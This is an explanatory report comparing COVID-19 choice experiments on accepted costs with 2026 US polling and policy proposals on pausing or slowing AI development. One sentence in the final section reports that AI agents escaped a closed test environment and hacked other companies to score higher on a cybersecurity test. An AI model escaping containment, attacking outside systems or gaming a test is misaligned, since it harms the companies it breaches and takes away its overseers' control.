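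People who trust others may also be more sociable. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* found that among people with little trust in politics, those who trusted other people more did less social distancing. The researchers suggest that trust in political institutions may restrain such people's wish to be with others.

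## How much cost would people accept when the price was stated?

About two-thirds of Americans say they would probably support closing schools for a couple of weeks in a future pandemic like COVID-19, and about as many would support closing indoor seating in restaurants and bars, according to *Americans’ support for future pandemic policies*. These answers do not measure how much lost schooling or income people would accept.

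Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support*, asked 212 people in the UK in June 2020 about their support for lockdown and about its side effects. On a scale from −5 to +5, support for the more popular parts of the first lockdown, such as closing pubs, averaged 3.96. The same people then compared the benefits of lockdown with its side effects, where a negative score meant that the side effect outweighed the benefits. The average was −1.23 for harm to individuals, such as worse mental health, and −1.01 for harm to society, such as deaths among people who avoided hospital.

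Someone who thinks a single side effect of a lockdown outweighs all its benefits ought to oppose it, so many of these people held contradictory views. They had probably never weighed the two sides together. The sample was small and leaned left, but a poll showing strong support could easily hide the same contradiction.

### How a choice experiment works

A choice experiment makes people weigh costs and benefits together. It is a survey in which people choose between policies whose costs and benefits vary, so that researchers can calculate their trade-offs. It has four steps:

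1. The researchers pick the consequences that matter, called attributes, such as deaths or lost income.
2. They give each attribute several levels, for example 8,000, 11,500, 15,000 or 18,500 deaths.
3. They combine the levels into pairs of imaginary policies, and each respondent chooses from several pairs in turn.
4. They calculate which weights on the attributes would make the observed choices most likely.

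The usual model gives each policy a score, called its utility:

utility = β₁ × deaths + β₂ × households losing income + … + chance

Each β is the weight of one attribute, and it is negative if people dislike the attribute. "Chance" covers everything else that affects a choice. If V is the score without the chance term, the share of people who choose policy A over policy B is

1 / (1 + exp(V of B − V of A))

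Suppose the weights are −0.2 for every 1,000 deaths and −0.1 for every 100,000 households that lose income. These numbers are invented.

| | Deaths | Households losing income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10,000 | 800,000 | −2.0 − 0.8 = −2.8 |
| Policy B | 14,000 | 400,000 | −2.8 − 0.4 = −3.2 |

Policy A scores 0.4 more, so the formula predicts that 60 percent of people will choose it. The formula gives each death a weight of 0.0002 and each household that loses income a weight of 0.000001, so people would accept income losses for up to 200 households to avoid one death. Under Policy A, only 100 households lose income for each life saved, which is why most people prefer it.

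Respondents choose between two policies, so they never have to say how many impoverished households a life is worth, a question few people could answer sensibly.

### Dutch rates of exchange

On 22 April 2020, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter asked about 1,000 Dutch adults to make nine choices each between strategies for easing the country's restrictions (*Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, 2020). The day before, the prime minister, Mark Rutte, had told a television audience of almost half the country that the government faced "diabolical dilemmas" over easing them. The survey described each strategy by seven consequences: deaths, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, children with lasting educational disadvantages, households with a large and lasting loss of income, a one-off tax, and pressure on health workers. Participants were not told which restrictions would produce these results,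 so they could not choose based on their views of particular measures, such as closing schools or bars.

The table shows how much of each harm people would accept, on average, to avoid one death. The first column of figures comes from a model that gives everyone the same weights. The second comes from a model that allows for groups with different weights, averaged across ages, sexes and levels of education.

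| Harm accepted to avoid one death | Same weights for everyone | Groups with different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting physical injuries | 10 | 12 |
| Lasting mental injuries | 15 | 20 |
| Children with lasting educational disadvantages | 18 | 37 |
| Households losing over 15% of income for over 3 years | 77 | 100 |

The figure for schoolchildren doubles when the model changes, although the choices are the same, so these rates are rough.

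On average, respondents would accept harm to 18 children for each death avoided, but that rate fits none of the three groups into which Chorus and colleagues sorted them. The ratios of the published weights imply that the largest group, about half the sample, would accept harm to roughly 60 children or 150 households for each death avoided. A second group, 29 percent of the sample and disproportionately well educated, cared about every kind of harm and would accept harm to only about 12 children or 54 households. The remaining 20 percent strongly disliked the tax and put no statistically detectable weight on deaths. Older people were over-represented in this last group, although the virus was most dangerous to them.

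The average respondent considered 10,000 more deaths as bad as a tax of €2,912 on every household. With about eight million Dutch households, that comes to €2.3 million for each death avoided. The Dutch road authority uses €2.6 million when it decides how much to spend on safer roads. The similarity suggests that people's answers were not unrealistic, but the evidence is weak because official figures of this kind often come from similar surveys.

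Judging by the model, a government can also raise support for a policy by reducing its worst side effects. In one pair of strategies, a predicted 54 percent would choose the first, which would leave 200,000 people with lasting mental injuries. If a mental health programme cut that number to 20,000, the predicted share would rise to 70 percent. Charging each household another €250 to pay for the programme would lower that share by only one percentage point.

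People's choices did not seem to depend on their own risk. Respondents who thought they or a relative were likely to catch the virus, or die of it, weighed the consequences much like everyone else. Foad and colleagues similarly found that support for lockdown followed people's sense of the threat to the country rather than to themselves or those close to them. These findings are some of the most direct evidence that people supported restrictions for reasons beyond self-protection, though people can express concern for others in a survey without giving anything up.

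Most of the costs in the Dutch study also fell on other people, and accepting income losses for 77 unnamed households is different from accepting one's own. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Portuguese choice experiment with 2,191 responses, tested losses to respondents' own income. For the first half of 2021, respondents would give up 30 percent of their income instead of 10 percent to avoid about 47 deaths a day, or roughly 8,500 over the six months. They objected less to a strict lockdown than to the poverty it might cause. They would accept a strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions to avoid about 24 deaths a day, but would let the share of the population at risk of poverty rise from 25 to 45 percent only if that avoided about 101 deaths a day.

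### Four groups of Americans

The range of opinion was even wider in the United States. Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson, in *Willingness to Accept Trade Offs Among COVID 19 Cases Social Distancing Restrictions*, surveyed 5,953 adults in May 2020, as states were starting to lift restrictions. Each person made ten choices between scenarios that differed in the share of the population infected by the end of the year (2 to 20 percent), when nonessential businesses would reopen, how many households would fall into poverty, and how many years the economy would take to recover. Respondents fell into four groups.

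| Group | Share | Main preference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk minimisers | 36% | As few infections as possible, almost whatever the economic cost |
| Waiters | 26% | Nonessential businesses closed until October |
| Pro-business | 25% | A faster recovery, even with an infection risk of up to 16% to save a year |
| Openers | 13% | Businesses open at once, even with an infection risk above 20% |

A government could not have satisfied both the risk minimisers and the openers, but these groups did not correspond to the two political parties. The model classified 44 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans as risk minimisers, compared with 27 percent of independents. Independents were the most likely to be openers, at 20 percent, followed by Republicans at 12 percent and Democrats at 6 percent.

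That is surprising, because Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about restrictions in March 2020. Reed and colleagues suggest that the parties disagreed mainly about what restrictions would achieve. A Republican who doubts that closing gyms prevents many infections and a Democrat who is sure that it does will answer a poll differently, even if they would make the same sacrifice for the same result. The experiment removed this disagreement by stating the results of each option. It also left out politicians' names, and party loyalty may have little influence when neither option is associated with a party.

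It is harder to understand why some people wanted businesses to stay closed even in a scenario where this would not reduce infections. They were more likely to have low incomes, to be non-white, or to be on a salary. Some may have had little money to spend in restaurants and salons. Others may have expected a treatment by the autumn, or not believed that reopening could be as safe as described.

A survey of 2,428 people in Missouri also found distinct groups, but more agreement about particular rules. Most participants would tolerate a ban on large gatherings and the closure of social and lifestyle venues (Eshun-Wilson, Mody and colleagues, 2021, *Public Preferences for Social Distancing Policy Measures*).

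### What 30,000 Dutch people advised

A week after the first Dutch experiment, a second one put people in the position of a government with limited hospital capacity. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, gave participants eight options for relaxing the restrictions between 20 May and 20 July 2020, with estimates of how each would affect deaths, injuries, incomes and pressure on the healthcare system. Participants could recommend any combination that increased that pressure by no more than 50 percent. The survey included a warning that an increase above 25 percent would overstretch the system and one above 40 percent would seriously overstretch it.

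The exercise drew 3,358 participants from a polling panel chosen to match the population in age and sex, and another 26,293 people volunteered after wide news coverage. On average, the panel recommended options that would add 28 percent to the pressure on healthcare, while the volunteers' choices would add 32 percent. A far larger share of the panel than of the volunteers advised against any relaxation. In the panel, 20 percent wanted to reopen bars, restaurants and entertainment venues and 45 percent opposed it, whereas more volunteers supported reopening them than opposed it. An open consultation can therefore make the public seem more eager to lift restrictions than it is.

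The most popular option in both samples was to reopen "contact professions", such as hairdressing, in which people work close to their customers. Many participants wanted to save small firms from bankruptcy. The two least popular options were to lift all restrictions in the northern provinces, where there were few infections, and to lift them for people who were immune. Some scientists had argued publicly for the northern plan. In a sample of written comments from 600 participants, 122 people said the northern plan would be impossible to enforce and 113 said it would undermine solidarity. Participants seemed to accept that some industries would reopen before others, but they disliked giving some people freedoms that others lacked.

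Many people recommended changes that they expected would not affect their own lives. This was true of 71 percent of those who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors and 69 percent of those who wanted to allow contact between close relatives in different households. Some in the second group expected no effect because they were already breaking the rule.

This time the researchers separated deaths by age. Participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. On 6 May, the day officials received the final results, the government announced that contact professions would reopen first. Mouter and colleagues do not know whether the results influenced that decision.

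### The price of civil liberties

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. For the main question, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during a crisis like the pandemic to protect the health and well-being of society. Anyone who answered 6 or more counted as willing.

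At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 percent of people were willing to give up some liberties, ranging from 42 percent in Japan to 83 percent in China. Willingness then fell modestly, by up to a fifth of a standard deviation, until mid-June 2020 as infections and fear declined. Over the whole period, about 75 percent of answers counted as willing, excluding China and South Korea, where the repeated survey did not run. People were more protective of particular liberties, with 61 percent willing to accept government control of the media and 57 percent willing to relax privacy protections or suspend democratic procedures.

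This question has the same weakness as an ordinary poll, because it doesn't specify which right would be given up or how many lives would be saved. A separate survey of 13,352 people in seven countries asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19 each of several policies would have to save for the respondent to support it. The average answer was about 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. In the same survey, 72 percent said they would sacrifice their own rights. Many of them evidently wanted a large benefit in return, although some may have chosen a number near 50 because they had no clear idea.

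People in the bottom quarter of the income distribution were 14 percentage points less willing to give up rights than people in the top quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. Differences in fear of the virus did not explain the general pattern. Alsan and colleagues suggest that people with little money or influence depend more on their formal rights.

Fear made people more willing to sacrifice their rights. When local deaths rose, people became more worried about health, and a rise in worry of one standard deviation made them 10.5 points more likely to say they would make that sacrifice. To test this more directly, the researchers showed a random half of participants outside China how exponential growth could overwhelm hospitals, and estimated an effect of 16 points for the same rise in worry. But the material raised worry by only about an eighth of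 a standard deviation, so it increased willingness by about 2 points. Local outbreaks also had a small effect, with a rise of one standard deviation in a region's weekly deaths increasing willingness by only 0.8 points. That figure excludes the effect of any alarm that spread through every region at once, which could have been larger.

Information could also have the opposite effect. In another experiment, with 8,206 people in five Western democracies, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told a randomly chosen group about infringements of civil liberties in China and South Korea. That group became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently (*The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*).

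### Can these answers be trusted?

A choice experiment works only if people accept the consequences it describes. The Americans who chose to wait may not have accepted them, and those who chose to reopen may have assumed that they could avoid infection whatever the stated risk. The method requires showing people different estimates for the same option, and some Dutch participants became suspicious when they discovered this. Governments have a harder task because they cannot promise that a restriction will save a particular number of lives.

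Wording and context also affected how many people would accept a cost. In *Willingness to Bear Economic Costs in the Fight Against the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 86.6 percent of participants would accept higher unemployment to reduce COVID-19, compared with 70.9 percent to reduce diseases caused by work. People may have had good reason to consider COVID-19 more urgent, but the difference disappeared when the cost was inflation, which about 70 percent would accept in either case. Willingness to accept a cost seems to depend on how closely people connect that cost with the danger.

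Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it offends people whatever the numbers, as exchanging lives for lower taxes can. Chorus and colleagues tested for this by including a penalty in their model for any strategy with both more deaths and lower taxes than its alternative. In the main version, about three-quarters of respondents disliked such strategies more than the deaths and taxes alone would explain, while the other quarter favoured them. But the penalty was hard to separate from the ordinary weights on deaths and taxes, and in simpler versions only about 10 percent of respondents showed an aversion.

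Deaths may also have little influence when they are only numbers on a screen. In the larger Dutch exercise, some participants read that reopening contact professions would cause 200 deaths among people over 70, while others read 1,000. By the published weights, the extra 800 deaths lowered the option's score by about 0.04. With equal consequences, the scores for reopening contact professions and reopening bars and restaurants differed by 0.49, the same effect as more than 9,000 deaths. Participants may have judged the health risk from the figure for hospital pressure or their own idea of how the virus spreads in a bar. Either way, the stated deaths had little effect on their advice, so the ratio of 168 to 100 describes a preference that hardly influenced it.

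The best evidence that stated choices match real ones comes from voting. Chorus and colleagues cite a Swiss study on immigration in which a well-designed choice experiment gave results similar to those of a referendum. This supports using choice experiments to predict which policies people would vote for, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would keep bearing the costs of those policies.

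Alsan and colleagues checked their questions against small decisions with real consequences. People who said they would protect civil liberties were more likely to want the researchers to promote petitions against lockdowns, curfews and compulsory vaccination, or to want them to donate $1,000 to groups such as Reporters Without Borders. But the money was the researchers', so respondents gave up nothing. More frightened people were also more interested in a contact-tracing app, although the researchers only offered them a link to it.

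Neither the Dutch nor the American researchers compared participants' choices with their actual spending or movements during the pandemic. The comparison would be difficult because people also stayed at home to protect themselves, however much they valued a stranger's life. In the larger Dutch exercise, 40 percent of participants said that being consulted made it easier to accept the government's final decision, but only 18 percent said it would make them more likely to follow the rules.

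## What does the public say now about slowing or pausing AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent said so, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report the results.

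Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 percent held that view in February. A Fox News poll of voters found 59 percent in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, and an Economist/YouGov poll found 71 percent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share who called the pace too fast was almost the same in the Pew survey as in AP-NORC's, but fewer people in the Pew survey called it about right or too slow, and 16 percent said they were not sure.

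Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop it. Support for a stop depends heavily on how pollsters describe it and which other options they offer. The polls below are all American, so they provide little evidence about opinion elsewhere.

### Pausing, slowing and banning

Some organisations that have polled the public about a pause have a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work with the institute, describe both campaigns in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The institute published its own poll, *The U.S.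 Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), in the same month as the statement.

The AI Policy Institute, which polls voters about AI, released an earlier set of results in *New Polling*, together with a call for AI legislation. Just Capital sells companies a service that compares their disclosures with public expectations, and its *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) presents a pause as a way to increase trust. Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Neither Verasight nor Quinnipiac University, which published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has an obvious stake in AI policy.

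| Pollster | Date and sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that could outperform people at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
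| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Just Capital | August 2026, 1,000 adults | Pausing or slowing AI so that each release can be evaluated more carefully | 72% for |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | Four options for the pace of development, including stopping and slowing | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

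Verasight found slightly more support for a pause than the Future of Life Institute did, so the sponsors' interests do not explain the majorities. Sponsors probably influence the results more through the wording they choose and the alternatives they offer.

The two 2025 polls asked about pauses that would end under very different conditions. Verasight's could end as soon as Congress passed a stricter law, while the Future of Life Institute's would last until someone proved the technology safe, which could take decades. Support was nearly equal, so respondents may not have thought much about how long a pause would last. Verasight also attributed the proposal to "some experts", which may have made it sound more authoritative.

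Just Capital combined pausing with slowing, so its 72 percent includes people who want AI companies to slow down but would oppose a halt. Quinnipiac offered the two separately, and more people chose slowing than pausing. The two answers together drew 77 percent, close to Just Capital's figure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When a poll offers only a pause, many of the people who support it may prefer a slowdown.

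In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a ban on building more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative. It was 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 percent when it was mandatory guardrails. The ban would last until research had shown such systems to be safe, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute calls a pause. Support for a ban on local data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, also varied. It was 57 percent when the alternative was unregulated data centres and 38 percent when it was regulated ones. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition, which seems right.

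But 21 percent may be too low an estimate of how many people would accept a halt. The guardrails option required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. People who believe companies can do this have little reason to want a ban, but those who propose a pause often doubt that anyone yet knows how. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they demonstrate that they can control it. If no company could demonstrate this, the rule would amount to a halt on such systems. The 82 percent is probably too high, because people tend to agree with a statement when they hear no argument against it.

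A forced choice also can't show who would accept both options. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring support for slowing AI and for banning advanced AI on separate seven-point scales.

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Support was highest for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. It was lowest for government testing of models for national-security risks, after respondents had read that critics thought this could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI. A formal safety review before release got 65 percent when the question included similar objections. None of the eight questions proposed a pause, so this range is not an estimate of support for one.

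### Has anyone asked what people would give up?

Just Capital came closest to asking about the downsides of a pause. It listed five possible consequences of pausing AI development and asked whether each would be a major problem. Forty percent said this about the United States losing technological or military dominance, 35 percent about the difficulty of getting international companies to cooperate, and 33 percent about more competition from Chinese models. Thirty percent said job losses among people who work for AI companies or build their infrastructure would be a major problem, and 26 percent said the same about a broader economic downturn.

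These figures do not measure willingness to pay. Someone who did not call a downturn a major problem may have thought that a pause would not cause one, or that they could live with it. The question also did not specify the size of the downturn, so one respondent may have imagined a bad quarter for technology shares and another a long recession. Most importantly, nobody had to choose between having the pause and avoiding the consequence.

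Since 72 percent supported pausing or slowing AI and 40 percent called lost dominance a major problem, at least 12 percent must have done both. Daily users of AI were among the strongest supporters, at 78 percent, but they were also more likely than the general public to call each of the five consequences a major problem. For example, 40 percent of daily users said this about a downturn, compared with 26 percent of the general public. Some of them may have weighed these problems and still wanted the pause, or they may never have compared the problems with the benefits, like the British respondents who supported lockdown while rating its side effects as worse than its benefits.

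Other pollsters have mentioned a cost in their questions. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not. A memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But slower development is hardly a cost to people who already think AI is moving too fast, and 77 percent in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

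The prospect of losing ground to China is a more serious test of support for slowing AI, because many supporters dislike that prospect. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 percent considered keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage more important than giving developers freedom to innovate.

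Most voters still prefer caution when pollsters raise competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage risks, and two in ten wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 found majority support for stricter regulation, even when pollsters suggested that it could make the United States lose its lead (Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Earlier research by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of China taking the lead could weaken support for restrictions, although only a minority still preferred rapid development.

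None of these questions specified the size of the loss. Falling behind could mean having a lead shrink from a year to six months, or permanently losing military superiority. Respondents may also disagree about whether the United States has a lead to lose. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. "Careful" is also easy to agree with, and could mean anything from an extra week of testing to a halt of several years.

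RealClearPolling describes a question that names a price, in which only 12 percent would support a data centre if it raised monthly energy prices by $50. This is a cost of building AI, so the result doesn't show what people would pay to pause it. It is also unclear whether the price made much difference. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July, found that only 14 percent supported new data centres in their area when no price was mentioned, though another 25 percent neither supported nor opposed them.

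Economists have also calculated willingness to pay from models, without surveying the public. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This figure follows from assumptions about what the planner values, and a voter who accepted the same risk estimate might refuse to give up even a tenth of that amount.

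A limited search found no survey experiment that attached a price, a specific delay or a measured loss to rivals to an AI pause. A choice experiment like those researchers ran during the pandemic could do so, for example by varying the length of the pause, the income each household would lose, the lead over China and the reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The existing polls can show that most Americans like the idea of slowing AI, but not how much they would sacrifice before changing their minds.

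### What do supporters want a pause to achieve?

Supporters of a pause want it for different reasons. When Just Capital asked them what they most wanted companies or governments to address during one, 21 percent named data privacy and security, 20 percent named AI safety, including loss of control, 16 percent named accuracy and reliability, and 10 percent named job losses. Another 23 percent gave no specific concern. A pause that ended once researchers solved the control problem might therefore disappoint many of its supporters.

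People worry about catastrophe when pollsters raise it. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

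### Party and trust

In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. The gap was similar in the Annenberg survey, where 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government has done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute found almost no gap in support for the rule against building AI smarter than humans before companies can control it, at 84 and 83 percent.

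One explanation is that people's answers about the present pace of AI development or the government's record partly reflect their views of President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI development because of China. A rule for the future gives people less reason to defend or attack a president. This can't be the whole explanation, because 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose a hypothetical ban over no regulation.

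People are more divided on international cooperation, which a pause would probably need to avoid giving rivals an advantage. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured independence. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55 percent supported shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed them, and the parties differed by only six points. The question compared such standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which may have made cooperation sound more familiar and less like a loss of independence.

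Few people trust the institutions that would have to run a pause. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent thought neither could do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Distrust of companies is a reason to want outside control of AI, but it does not settle who should have that control. In the Just Capital survey, the most popular choice to monitor AI safety was a federal agency similar to the one that regulates food and drugs, but only 23 percent chose it. Another 18 percent chose an industry coalition, and 20 percent were unsure. The Future of Life Institute found more agreement, with around half of adults preferring scientific organisations to decide the direction of advanced AI. In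 the Just Capital survey, 55 percent said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, but most of them said only a little.

### How much do people care, and is opinion changing?

AI is a low priority for most voters. In a July 2026 poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2 percent called it the most important issue facing the country and another 2 percent ranked it second. By comparison, 8 percent ranked crime first or second, and 6 percent ranked the environment and climate change that high. The poll came before the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown that September, so the figure for AI may since have risen. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this does not show that it will decide their own votes.

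About 60 percent of Americans already supported the call for a six-month AI pause in 2023, according to Roussel and colleagues. TIME cites AI Policy Institute polling from before the 2024 election in which 82 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Support for a pause in 2025 and 2026 polls is somewhat higher than 60 percent, but the proposals differ too much to show a trend.

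Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Only 27 percent of all adults trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

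Demand for regulation has risen slowly, if at all. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of respondents who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who think it has done too little rose from 65 percent in February and March 2026 to 68 percent in June and July, but that change could be due to chance.

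Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the same two Annenberg surveys. Most respondents took both surveys, and opposition among them rose by about as much, so a different sample cannot explain the rise. Opinion about AI can evidently change within months when people are asked about something that might be built near them.

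## What does the COVID-19 record suggest about sustaining support for an AI pause?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

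Since then, politicians and company heads have proposed everything from a two-week wait to a permanent ban. These proposals would place very different burdens on the public.

### Who would pay, and for how long?

The open letter calls only for preparing to slow AI, which would take some public money and officials' time but wouldn't cost anyone a product or a job. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that placed the need for it "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Agreeing to prepare is a bit like agreeing that a government should stockpile masks, so it predicts little about support for a slowdown that has already begun.

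Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went further in November. Under his plan, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The companies and their shareholders would bear most of the cost. The wait itself would not stop a company from selling the new model, so customers would mainly notice a delay in later models. Each wait would be short, but another would follow every major model. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, which could cost much more.

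The waits might achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. In September, Amodei (2026) had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

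Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Amodei calls this six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Investors do not seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news (Parekh (2026), in *AI*), but this is weak evidence of how they would react to a long halt.

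The best-known advocate of a full pause is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. In August he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause or face action by the Senate (Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). In September he presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

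A full pause would place heavier burdens on more people. AI companies would probably lay off staff, construction workers would lose jobs on data centres, and pension funds that own technology shares would lose value. Sick people might wait longer for treatments that better AI could have helped find. How long the pause lasted would depend on the conditions for ending it.

Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks voters already want a pause. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), he argues that the revolt against data centres in the November elections was really about AI, and that the way to stop AI is to target the chips it runs on. But people can also object to a data centre because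 of its noise or its effect on electricity prices, so these votes are weak evidence of support for a pause.

### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

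Sacks has a point about audits if the law requires them for every model. His objection is much weaker against the waiting period, which is meant for models that advance the frontier, because small firms do not train those.

The charge could reduce public support even when it is wrong, because most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies. Some people who want strict rules share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

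Sacks does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. In September he told them to do so without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline them and no approval regime was needed (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic's own conduct shows the difficulty of slowing down voluntarily. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that its 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. A company that waits alone risks falling behind those that do not, which is why Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma.

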